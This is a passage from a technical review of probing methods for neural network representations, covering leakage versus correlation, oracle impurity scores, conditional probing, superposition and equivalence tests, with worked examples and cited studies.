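They applied this to wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. At the best layer for each task, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, these scores don't show whether the speaker's identity or the speech sounds matter more to the representation. The encoding probe measures both contributions on one scale, and speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity at every layer.

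The two kinds of probe diverged most in a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, the full set of features explained almost all of the variance, but without speaker identity, the remaining features explained almost none. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds there with better than baseline accuracy, although the sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. A researcher comparing only ordinary probe scores would have overestimated the importance of speech sounds in those layers.

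Shen and colleagues also asked whether grammatical information was merely a by-product of word identity. Removing the grammatical features made the reconstruction worse even when word vectors remained in the regression, in both BERT and the speech networks. Word vectors contributed more than grammar, but that ranking is less certain because they also had more dimensions. Compressing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution to wav2vec2 to about 57 per cent of its original size, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to about 29 per cent. Comparing the same group of features across layers or networks avoids this problem. The study included only trained networks, however, so there is no untrained baseline for these contributions.

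## Why can an off-target chunk predict the target?

An off-target chunk can predict a variable for two reasons. The variable may be correlated with what the chunk is meant to carry, as position is with size when large objects tend to appear on the left. There may also be leakage, where the chunk carries information about the variable beyond what the correlation implies. Only leakage counts against the claim that the representation is divided.

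### How much a correlation explains

For linear probes, the effect of a correlation has a simple formula. Scale position (A) and size (B) so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

A = ρB + e

where e is the part of position that is uncorrelated with size. Suppose chunk 2 carries information about A only through B, so that e is also uncorrelated with every coordinate of the chunk. Each coordinate's covariance with A is then ρ times its covariance with B. Since the weights of a linear regression depend linearly on these covariances, the best probe for A is the best probe for B with every weight multiplied by ρ, and its predictions have ρ² times the variance. With enough data and a negligible ridge penalty, R² is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the target. Therefore

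R²(A) = ρ² · R²(B)

where both scores come from chunk 2. The same formula with A and B exchanged applies to chunk 1.

In the example matrix from earlier, the matched scores were 0.81 for chunk 1 and 0.64 for chunk 2. If the correlation between position and size is 0.6, ρ² is 0.36 and the off-target scores compare with their expected values as follows:

| Off-target score | Observed | Expected from the correlation | Excess |
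|---|---|---|---|
| B from chunk 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.29 | 0.01 |
| A from chunk 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23 | 0.13 |

The correlation accounts for nearly all of chunk 1's off-target score, so chunk 1 shows no sign of leakage. Chunk 2's score for predicting position is 0.13 higher than its information about size can explain, which is evidence of leakage.

Correlation between the variables also limits the gap between matched and off-target scores. If two chunks each held a perfect copy of their own variable, their off-target scores would still be 0.36 with ρ at 0.6 and 0.81 with ρ at 0.9, and in the second case the gap would be only 0.19. This may be why the gaps in the TextWorld experiment were so small, but checking that would require a measure of how well one object's true state predicts another's.

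An off-target score can also be lower than the formula predicts. Suppose chunk 2 contains the single number B − 0.6A, which is size with the part correlated with position removed. It predicts B with an R² of 0.64, as before, but its R² for A is 0 instead of the expected 0.23. That R² is 0 because the chunk's value is computed by subtracting a multiple of position from size, so a negative excess doesn't prove that a chunk is free of the other variable.

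The formula also assumes accurate labels. Suppose chunk 2 records an object's size perfectly, but the size labels are so noisy that it predicts them with an R² of only 0.64. The noise also weakens the measured correlation between size and position. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the correlation between true size and position is 0.6/√0.64 = 0.75, and chunk 2 would predict position with an R² of 0.56. Because the formula gives an expected R² of 0.23, this would look like severe leakage even though there is none.

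### Purity and oracle matrices

A correlation coefficient measures only straight-line relationships. A more general approach is to train probes on the true variables themselves and measure how well each variable predicts the others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built their impurity measure this way for concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict human-readable properties, called concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use them to predict a label, such as its species.

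Row i, column j of their purity matrix is the AUROC for predicting concept j from the network's representation of concept i. The oracle matrix repeats the calculation with the true value of concept i in place of the representation, so its off-diagonal entries show what correlations alone make possible. For k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

OIS = (2/k) · ‖purity matrix − oracle matrix‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Since AUROC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, no entry can differ by more than 0.5, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

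To test the score, they generated five correlated yes-or-no concepts and represented each by one number, between 0.95 and 1 for yes and between 0 and 0.05 for no. In the pure version, the exact value within the range was random. In the impure version, they cut each range into 16 slices and used the slice to record the other four concepts, so all five could be read from any one number. The impurity score rose from 4.7 per cent in the pure version to 22.6 per cent in the impure one, while SAP (48.7 and 48.8 per cent) and DCI's disentanglement score (99.99 and 99.50 per cent) barely changed. The result depends on nonlinear probes, because a linear regression on one of these numbers would recover almost none of the hidden information when nearly all of the number's variance reflects its own concept.

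The impurity score has a weakness that the running example makes plain. With R² in place of AUROC, the oracle matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.36 elsewhere. Subtracting it from the observed matrix gives:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Chunk 2 | 0.00 | −0.36 |

About 98 per cent of the sum of squares comes from the diagonal, where the chunks predict their own variables imperfectly. The one entry with leakage is exactly 0, because chunk 2 predicts position as well as a perfect record of size would. Since chunk 2 is far from a perfect record of size, this accuracy is a sign of leakage.

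### Six concepts in lung scans

The same problem appears in a real network. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, trained a concept bottleneck model to judge from CT scans whether lung nodules are malignant. They split its 384 hidden channels into six groups of 64 and used each group to predict one property that radiologists rate, such as how spiky or sharply outlined the nodule is. They then trained small nonlinear probes to predict each of the six properties from each group, and repeated this for 15 models trained on different parts of the data or from different random starts.

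They separated the impurity score into its parts. The mean diagonal measures how well each group predicts its own concept. The excess is the mean off-diagonal AUROC minus the mean off-diagonal AUROC of the oracle matrix. Across the five kinds of model they compared, the diagonal contributed 54 to 60 per cent of the squared impurity score, so they concluded that the score mostly measures how weakly the groups predict their own concepts.

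Separating the parts also showed an effect that was not visible in the total. Under an earlier training procedure, giving each concept its own group lowered the excess by 0.024 compared with letting every concept draw on all 384 channels. The reduction appeared in all five divisions of the data and remained when the shared channels were compressed to 64 dimensions. The impurity score was nearly the same with and without the groups, at 0.349 and 0.347.

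In the final model, AUROC averaged 0.694 on the diagonal and about 0.685 off-target, a gap of only about 0.01. The off-target excess over the oracle level of 0.680 was 0.005, so by this measure there is almost no leakage. The six concepts are so strongly related that even a perfect record of one predicts the others with an AUROC of 0.68.

However, these groups are nowhere near perfect records of their own concepts, and a version of the correlation formula for AUROC shows why that matters. Suppose concept B is present in a share p₁ of the cases that have concept A and in a share p₀ of the cases that don't. Take a chunk that carries information about A only through B, and draw one case with A and one without. If both have B or both lack it, the chunk can do no better than a coin toss. If they differ, the chunk ranks them as well as it ranks cases by B. Adding up the possibilities gives

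AUROC(A) − 0.5 = (p₁ − p₀) · (AUROC(B) − 0.5)

Without leakage, the off-target score's advantage over chance is a fixed fraction of the matched score's advantage. That fraction is 0.180/0.5, or 0.36, in the oracle matrix, but the ratio in the final model is 0.185/0.194, or 0.95. At the oracle fraction, groups with a matched AUROC of 0.694 would reach only about 0.57 on the other concepts, but they reach 0.685.

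Parveen and Zia report this comparison as a normalised excess, which is 0.597 for the final model (0 would mean no leakage). They conclude that the model does not leak beyond what the concept correlations imply, but this is true only when it is compared with perfect records of the concepts. The normalised excess may, however, exaggerate the leakage. The labels are averages of radiologists' opinions reduced to yes or no, so a group that tracks the finer rating could predict the other concepts better than the label does. The safest reading is that the groups are barely specialised, and that correlations among the concepts explain some unknown part of this.

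Measures based on mutual information also compare a chunk with the true variable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two of them for four concept-based models. Interconcept leakage is the information that two predicted concepts share minus the information that the two true concepts share. Concept-task leakage is the same calculation for a concept and the final label. One model scored 0.0017 on concept-task leakage, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, but only because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026) sets negative values of concept-task leakage to zero before averaging. A representation that records its own concept poorly can therefore carry extra information about the label and still score zero.

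*CBM-Bench* measures purity separately, as the gap between the best and second-best predictors of each concept. It does not use an oracle to correct this gap, so correlated concepts will lower it even in a perfectly divided network.

### When the matched score comes from a correlate

Correlations can also inflate matched scores. If ρ were 0.9, a chunk that contained only a perfect copy of size would predict position with an R² of 0.81, the same as chunk 1's matched score. With ρ at 0.6, size alone could account for at most 0.36, so chunk 1 must contain information beyond size. That information could still be an unmeasured correlate of position rather than position itself.

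In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined how well a probe can detect its target from correlates alone. They trained linear probes on ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object, each from 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any images of horses. On the same held-out images, the first probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the second probes 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

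The weights of the two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.44 for probes trained on sinks and on toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlates. That may be too strong, since the second probe learns from the first one's mistakes and so tends to point in a similar direction. Some of the false positives presumably also share real features of the object, such as the legs and coat of a cow mistaken for a horse. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74 per cent accuracy without any examples of the target, which makes 81 per cent much less impressive.

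When researchers know where in the input a variable is visible, they can test directly whether a model relies on its correlates. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give the example of a model that detects "red fruit" by the presence of a fruit bowl. They mask or alter the parts of an image that are irrelevant to a concept and measure how much the model's prediction of that concept changes. Many of the models they tested failed, even on datasets in which no shortcut was available. The same test would work for a matched probe, since a probe that reads an object's size should give the same answer when everything except the object is covered.

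### Conditional probing

To separate leakage from correlation more directly, researchers can give the probe the correlated variable and test whether the chunk adds anything. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation. The result is the difference:

conditional score = score(baseline and representation) − score(baseline)

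The test for whether chunk 2 leaks information about position uses the object's true size as its baseline. Size alone predicts position with an R² of 0.36. If chunk 2 carries information about position only through size, adding it to the baseline does not improve the prediction, no matter how accurately it records size. This baseline avoids the problem with the oracle matrix.

The decoding matrix alone doesn't determine the gain, but the gain is easy to calculate if each chunk is a single number that correlates positively with both variables. Size and chunk 2 together then predict position with an R² of 0.40, which is 0.04 more than size alone. Adding chunk 1 to the true position raises the R² for size by less than 0.001, so the conclusion is still that only chunk 2 leaks. The gain of 0.04 is smaller than the earlier excess of 0.13 because it counts only what chunk 2 adds when size is already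 known exactly.

Conditional probing also exposes the chunk that contained B − 0.6A. An ordinary probe could not predict position from it at all, but a probe also given the true size can recover position exactly by subtracting one from the other. The conditional score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

Hewitt and colleagues designed the method for a different problem. ELMo's first contextual layer makes words easier to identify than the second does, which complicates comparing the two. They used the network's context-independent word vectors as the baseline. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt shows why subtracting separate scores isn't enough. In his example, a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one, as when "record" is a verb. In a sample sentence, the word vectors alone give 75 per cent of the tags correctly and the representation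 alone gives 25 per cent, so subtraction yields −50 points. Together they give every tag correctly, so the conditional score is 25 points.

In ELMo, the first layer's advantage over the second on parts of speech was 0.04 bits with simple subtraction (0.20 versus 0.16) and 0.02 bits with conditional probing (0.22 versus 0.20). About half of the apparent difference between the layers therefore came from information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word vectors faded, while the part that depends on context persisted into much deeper layers.

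The method controls only for variables that researchers have measured, and only as accurately as they have measured them. If the size labels are noisy, a chunk that records the true size can improve the prediction of position without any leakage. The baseline must also be in a form that a linear probe can use. For example, if position depends on the square of size, the baseline should include the square.

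### Breaking the correlation in the data

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can remove the correlation by varying position and size independently. When ρ is 0, the formula predicts an off-target R² of 0, so any reliable score above 0 is leakage. The same data also prevent the correlates that the researchers varied from inflating the matched score, but correlates they overlooked could still inflate it.

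With natural data, a balanced test set can help show whether a classifier has learned a correlated attribute instead of the target. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a hair-colour task in which 98 per cent of the training images follow a link between hair colour and gender. The 1,000 test images contain every combination of the two equally often, so a classifier that had learned gender instead of hair colour would score no better than chance.

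To measure leakage with a decoding matrix, both the training and the test examples should be free of correlations between the variables. If a chunk contains only size, and a probe for position is trained on data where the two have a correlation of 0.6, the probe learns to predict 0.6 times the size. On test data without the correlation, its average squared error is 1 + 0.36, which gives an R² of −0.36. This test exposes a probe that depends on a correlate, but a negative score doesn't rule out leakage, because the probe may have used the correlate instead of weaker information about position in the same chunk.

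Balancing the probes' examples does not undo what the network learned from its own training data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on pictures of simple shapes. In one model's training pictures, the background colour matched the label's class 75 per cent of the time. On clean pictures, both models had about the same concept accuracy, which corresponds to the matched score, but the one trained with coloured backgrounds had trouble predicting the label and had higher impurity scores. The researchers suspect that its concept representations also encoded the background.

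Balancing is impossible if the correlate is unknown. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes rescaling the representation before fitting the probe, so that its directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. The paper reports substantial gains on several benchmarks without using any information about the correlate. However, whitening cannot be a complete remedy, because it does not change the predictions of an unpenalised linear regression. The benefit must come from how a penalty or an optimiser affects which probe is fitted.

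### Is leakage always a fault?

Some researchers now defend leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If the list for classifying animals omits scales, a network that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Accurate predictions then require information that a representation of only those concepts would lack.

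The main experiment used photographs of birds and only 22 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6 per cent of the species correctly. A hybrid model with 500 additional units, which could encode any useful information, reached 73.3 per cent, with almost the same AUROC on the concepts (93.7 and 93.9 per cent). The hybrid's predictions also improved when the true concept values replaced its own. For a typical species, 4.3 of the hybrid's five most heavily weighted units matched the restricted model's top five concepts, about as many as two restricted models shared.

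Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign if the extra information covers whatever the concepts miss about the label, and the information about each concept stays in the component that a user would correct. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage can do harm. Several leaky models stopped benefiting from corrections until training penalised the errors they made with all the concepts set to their true values.

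A test of division depends on where the extra information is. The hybrid model could keep its 22 concept units cleanly separated and put everything else in the other 500. A decoding matrix of the concept units would then still show large gaps, so the argument is not a reason to ignore size information in the position chunk.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, take the opposite view and penalise information about the input in the concept layer. Accuracy on bird species rose for every type of model they tested, for instance from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent in one and from 75.9 to 77.8 in another. Removing excess information therefore needn't reduce accuracy, though results on a set of animal photographs were mixed. Even their best bird model was far less accurate than a network with no concept layer, which reached 91.9 per cent. This fits Espinosa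 Zarlenga's point that the concepts leave something out.

The two conditions for benign leakage are too weak. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can satisfy the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, and still make arbitrarily larger errors after someone corrects a concept. This can happen when the rest of the network has adapted to the mistake. Suppose a network reaches the right output of 1 by adding a residual of 1 to a concept value of 0, which should have been 1. Correcting the concept changes the output to 2. In their experiments, training on fully corrected concepts did not reliably prevent harm when users corrected only some of them. Adding a penalty for any correction that increased the error reduced the harm substantially.

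Less leakage doesn't guarantee better results elsewhere either. *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (Pan, 2026) studied networks that sort particle collisions into signal and background. Pan split the representation into a physics channel for this task and a nuisance channel for differences in detector conditions. The off-target score is the AUROC for telling signal from background using the nuisance channel. On simulated Higgs boson decays, the split lowered this score from 0.961 to 0.593, while the task AUROC stayed at 0.989. Probes could still recover a label that Pan inserted directly, so a broken probe did not cause the drop.

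Physicists use such networks to estimate how strong a signal is, and the estimate must stay accurate when detector conditions change in ways their statistical model omits. Pan measured the largest resulting bias for networks that detect top quarks. Across 18 trained models, the rank correlation between leakage and bias was 0.036. In three of six comparisons where leakage fell by at least 0.05, the bias did not fall.

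Pan then fixed the procedure in advance and repeated the comparison on new data with three random starts. Leakage fell by more than 0.31 each time, but the bias rose in two of the three:

| Random start | Change in leakage (AUROC) | Bias before the split | Bias after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.336 | 0.0134 | 0.0224 |
| 2 | −0.318 | 0.0048 | 0.0146 |
| 3 | −0.318 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 |

Three runs of one kind of network cannot show how often this happens, and Pan limits the conclusion to the procedure tested. The proposed explanation is that leakage is an average over all collisions, while the bias can depend mostly on small changes among the few collisions with the highest signal scores.

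## What does a failed off-target probe show?

When a linear probe for position scores at chance on the chunk that should carry size, the chunk may still contain information about position. The information may be in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or too faint for the probe to learn from the available examples. It may also appear only when a probe reads several chunks together.

### Encoding does not imply decodability

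Su and Zhang define the two properties separately. A chunk h encodes a variable M if their mutual information, I(h; M), exceeds some positive threshold. A family of probes decodes M from h if it contains a probe R whose expected loss is below a tolerance ε:

E[loss(R(h), M)] < ε

Encoding depends only on the chunk and the variable. Decodability also depends on which probes the researcher allows and how much error is acceptable.

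Their Proposition 1 states that a chunk can encode a variable without any probe decoding it. The proof uses the earlier example of a chunk that contains only M², now with M normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1. Every probe's prediction is some function g(M²), which is the same for M and −M and therefore uncorrelated with M. The expected squared error is

E[(g(M²) − M)²] = E[g(M²)²] + E[M²] ≥ 1

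Always predicting 0 gives an error of exactly 1, so no probe of any kind improves on a constant guess.

A claim of division is harder to defend when the chunk, unlike M², completely determines the variable but a linear probe still fails to decode it.

### Two bits in one chunk

Suppose a chunk contains two independent random bits, a and b, and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Whatever the value of a, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true of b. The best linear regression therefore has an R² of 0, and any weighted sum of the two bits has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units is perfect:

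a xor b = max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes on a network trained on Othello moves to decode whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for a network with random weights. The probes could hardly tell black from white, since a probe that identified the empty squares (about 53 per cent of the total) and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on about 23.5 per cent.

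A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. On the random network its error stayed above 25 per cent, so the probe was not simply computing the colours from the raw moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the choice of piece colour as the target. The network stores whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, and linear probes read this almost perfectly. A piece's colour is the exclusive-or of that feature and whose turn it is.

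### Two bits in two chunks

If bit a is now in chunk 2 and bit b is in chunk 3, no probe on either chunk alone can predict their exclusive-or, however powerful the probe, but a nonlinear probe that reads both chunks can predict it perfectly.

Off-target probes can miss even linear information when it is spread across chunks. Suppose chunk 2 contains x + n and chunk 3 contains n, where x is an object's position, with a variance of 1, and n is unrelated variation with a variance of 99. A linear probe for position has an R² of 0.01 on chunk 2 and 0 on chunk 3. A linear probe on both chunks can subtract n and recover x exactly, for an R² of 1. Every off-target score in a column of the decoding matrix can therefore be near 0 even when the off-target chunks together determine the variable. To claim that only chunk 1 carries position, researchers need a joint probe on all the other chunks.

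Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score to detect information spread over several chunks. A concept's niche is the set of chunks whose absolute correlation with the true concept exceeds a threshold β. For a chunk with several coordinates, they use the largest correlation of any coordinate. A small nonlinear classifier then predicts the concept from all the chunks outside the niche, and its AUROC is the niche impurity NIⱼ(β) of concept j. The overall score averages this over k concepts and all thresholds:

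NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σⱼ NIⱼ(β) dβ

Neither of the two bits is correlated with their exclusive-or, so both fall outside the exclusive-or's niche, where the classifier can combine them. If the chunks outside every niche were uninformative, the score would be 0.5.

Averaging over thresholds makes the score hard to interpret, however. Suppose a representation is perfectly divided, and each chunk has a correlation of 0.6 with its own concept, which it predicts with an AUROC of 0.86. At thresholds above 0.6, even the matched chunk falls outside the niche, so the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.86 = 0.64, although nothing has leaked. Unlike the oracle impurity score, this score also doesn't account for correlations among the true concepts. If the hypothesis specifies the matched chunk in advance, it is simpler to leave out that chunk and train a new probe on everything else.

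### Faint variables and learning curves

A chunk can also contain a variable in perfectly linear form but at very low variance. Suppose one coordinate is 0.01x, where x again has a variance of 1, and no other coordinate is related to x. Even if the probe could ignore all the others, a ridge penalty of λ would shrink its prediction from x to sx. With n training examples and a coordinate variance of σ²,

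s = nσ² / (nσ² + λ) and R² = 1 − (1 − s)²

Here σ² is 0.0001. With λ = 1, the results are:

| Training examples | R² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 |

The chunk determines x exactly in every row, but researchers with 100 examples would probably report that it contains no information about x. In a real chunk, the probe would also fit noise in the unrelated coordinates, which would lower the scores further. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance fixes this example, but it may not help if the faint direction is spread across many coordinates.

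The table is a learning curve, which researchers can produce for any probe by training it on larger and larger subsets of the data. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained five probes on each subset, with sizes from 128 to 32,768 examples per class. If an off-target score is still rising at the largest size, it underestimates what the probe could extract. A curve that stays flat at chance is better evidence that the information is absent, though the curve in the example above would also look flat up to 100 examples.

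Zhu and colleagues also calculate how many examples guarantee that a probe is close to the best of its kind. For a representation of 4,096 numbers and a margin of 0.05 in accuracy, they get 40,000, but they mistakenly take the number of possible probes to be 2³² times the number of weights. Each weight can vary independently, so the correct number is 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights, and their formula then requires about 73 million examples. Such guarantees are extremely conservative, and a learning curve is a more practical guide to how many examples a probe needs.

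### Injected signals

Researchers can also test a probe's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal to the chunk and checking whether the probe detects it. Pan did this with the nuisance channel of the particle-collision network. A probe had an accuracy of 0.247 at identifying which of five simulated conditions applied, compared with 0.200 for shuffled labels. After Pan appended an explicit code for the condition, accuracy rose to 1. This rules out a broken probe, but an explicit code is about the easiest signal to detect, so the same probe could still miss a variable as faint as the one in the table.

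Su and Zhang injected signals of graded strength to test whether an image network's 512-number representation of drone videos contained the speed at which a drone approached or receded. They rescaled the numbers to equal variance, kept the two leading principal components and fitted a ridge probe. The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.080 with the true speed.

They then added an artificial feature alongside the two components. At the 5 per cent significance level, the probe detected it in 95 per cent of trials when its intended correlation with speed was 0.45, and in every trial at 0.60. But when they added the feature to the original 512 numbers, the probe never detected it, even at a correlation of 0.79, because the two leading components left it out. Increasing the feature's variance by a factor of up to 500 didn't help, because the rescaling undid the increase. An injected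 signal therefore has to be added before any processing to test more than the last step.

### More features than dimensions

Linear probes can also fail because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), these features interfere with each other when they occur together. Superposition can still work if few features are active for any one input.

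A small example shows the difficulty for a linear probe. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, a₁, a₂ and a₃, at 120 degrees to one another, so that they add up to zero. The representation is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃

where the strengths z are never negative and at most two features are active at once. Every h then lies along one of the directions or between two of them, which shows which features are active and how strongly. A nonlinear decoder can recover all three strengths exactly. A linear probe for feature 1 would have to output 1 for a₁ and 0 for both a₂ and a₃. But a₃ = −a₁ − a₂, so a probe that is right about a₁ and a₂ must output −1 for a₃.

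If features 1 and 2 are the only ones in the training data, that probe still gets a perfect score. On a new input with features 1 and 3 active, it outputs z₁ − z₃. When the two are equally strong, the output is 0, the same as if feature 1 were absent.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with sparse coding on simulated representations, withholding certain combinations of features from training. For each input, sparse coding searches for a small set of features that reproduces the representation. The task was to predict whether one feature's strength exceeded 0.5. With up to 500 features, accuracy on the withheld combinations was 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for sparse coding. With many more features, sparse coding failed to learn the right directions and became less accurate than the probes. When the researchers supplied the true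 directions, its accuracy stayed at about 0.97.

Sparse coding and linear probes performed almost equally well on real language models. Across eight text-classification tasks, sparse coding averaged 92.4 per cent and linear probes 92.2 per cent with Pythia-70M. With Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 95.8 and 95.6 per cent. None of these tasks withholds combinations of concepts, so they don't test the failure seen in the simulations. How often that failure affects probes on real models remains unknown.

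Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions linear and nonlinear decoders need. They distinguish linear representation, where h is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where linear probes can recover the features. With m features and at most k active at once, nonlinear decoding needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, while linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding, compared with 4,096 in a typical language model. These estimates are rough because they treat unknown constant factors as 1.

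They also describe the worst case. In a representation with d dimensions, each other active feature typically shifts the probe's output by about 1/√d. If all k shifts have the same sign, they add up to k/√d, so d must grow with k². For most inputs the signs differ and the total is closer to √k/√d, so d needs to grow only with k. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a version of this for random feature directions. Without noise, all m errors stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

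d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a probability of 95 per cent, this gives about 14,000 dimensions. A researcher who probes for one feature needs only that feature's error to be small, so m becomes 1 and the result falls to about 3,000, which fits within the representation's 4,096 dimensions. Superposition therefore need not prevent a linear probe from working on a whole representation, but a chunk of 64 coordinates has much less room.

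Features may be harder to detect linearly in trained networks than among random directions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 released sets of feature directions. As the number of active features rises, eventually no linear rule can reliably detect at least one of the features. In all 40 sets, this happened with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in random sets of the same size. This is also a worst-case result, because it concerns the most vulnerable feature in each set.

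### Stronger decoders

High capacity is a drawback in a matched probe because the probe may compute the variable itself. It helps support a claim of absence, however, because a failure is stronger evidence when the decoder could have used the information in many forms. Cloud and colleagues' off-target result is stronger for this reason, since they used three-layer decoders for the two halves of an image code.

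*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) applies this check to CLIP, probing the vector at the end of a text for the spatial relation the text describes. At the last layer, a linear probe scored 0.066 and a probe with two hidden layers scored only 0.086, while a linear probe on word counts reached 0.359. The paper concludes that the vector has lost the relation, and the small gain makes a nonlinear code less likely. But on word counts, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one, so a more flexible probe isn't always a stronger test.

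The same problem weakens a result in *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), which compares the two kinds of probe at 19 layers of four audio-language models. The nonlinear probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 above it, and was 1 point lower on average. The paper treats the linear scores as close to the ceiling for any decoder. However, a nonlinear probe with enough data should do at least as well as a linear one. Its lower average suggests that limited data or training reduced its accuracy, so its scores can't establish a ceiling.

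Several decoders can fail even when a network is able to produce the answer. Nadaf studied 72 combinations of a model and a task. In 10 of them, adding a vector to the model's activity made it perform the task, but applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate activity did not reveal the answer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10. In the other five, every decoder failed, but the model still answered correctly 46 to 90 per cent of the time with the added vector. The model may have computed those answers only in later layers, so this doesn't prove that the probed activity encoded them. But the failure of three decoders is weak evidence about what the rest of the network can compute.

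### Putting a bound on what is missing

Researchers often call an off-target score "at chance" because it does not differ significantly from chance. A small enough study will produce that result for almost any chunk. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data rule out effects that large. The method sets limits at that distance above and below chance and runs a one-sided test against each. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, at the 5 per cent level this amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the limits, which researchers should set before seeing the data.

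Suppose an off-target AUROC below 0.55 would be negligible. Two studies both obtain 0.51, one with a 90 per cent interval of 0.48 to 0.54 and the other with 0.42 to 0.60. Neither result differs significantly from chance. However, only the upper limit matters for leakage, so the first study can rule out an AUROC of 0.55 but the second can't.

For one probe result, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an effect interval of −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, from a design that could reliably detect effects of 0.335 or more. The paper therefore claims only that any effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Su and Zhang could rule out much less because they had data from only 22 flight paths. After correcting for multiple tests, the smallest correlation they could detect 80 per cent of the time was 0.599. Their observed correlation of 0.080 is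 therefore compatible with a moderately strong signal, even in the two components they kept.

An equivalence test can also support the claim that a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one, to within a stated margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe in ten models, with a margin of 0.03 in their partial correlation with the target. If the average difference were 0, the standard deviation of the differences across models would have to be below about 0.052 to establish equivalence. The claim would still cover only the nonlinear probe tested.

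### What a failed linear probe does establish

With enough data and a negligible penalty, a linear probe has an R² of 0 only if the target is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the chunk. A failure then is good evidence that the variable is not linearly available there, at least for the kind of inputs tested. If so, a later component that only takes weighted sums of the chunk can't extract the variable either. An MLP can, because its hidden units can compute something like the two-unit formula for exclusive-or.

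In the position and size example, a near-zero score for position on chunk 2 would support the claim that chunk 2 makes size linearly available but not position. The claim that chunk 2 contains no information about position would also need the stronger decoders and the bounds. In the Othello network, it was close to correct to say that colour was not linearly available, but saying that there was no information about colour would have been wrong for nearly every occupied square.

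## When is the difference between two scores fair and real?

A matched score may be higher than an off-target score only because the two measurements weren't comparable. The chunks may differ in size or scale, and the variables may have different numbers of classes. Even in a fair comparison, a gap can arise by chance, and mistakes in splitting the data or choosing which results to report can create a gap or enlarge it.

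### Chunks of unequal size

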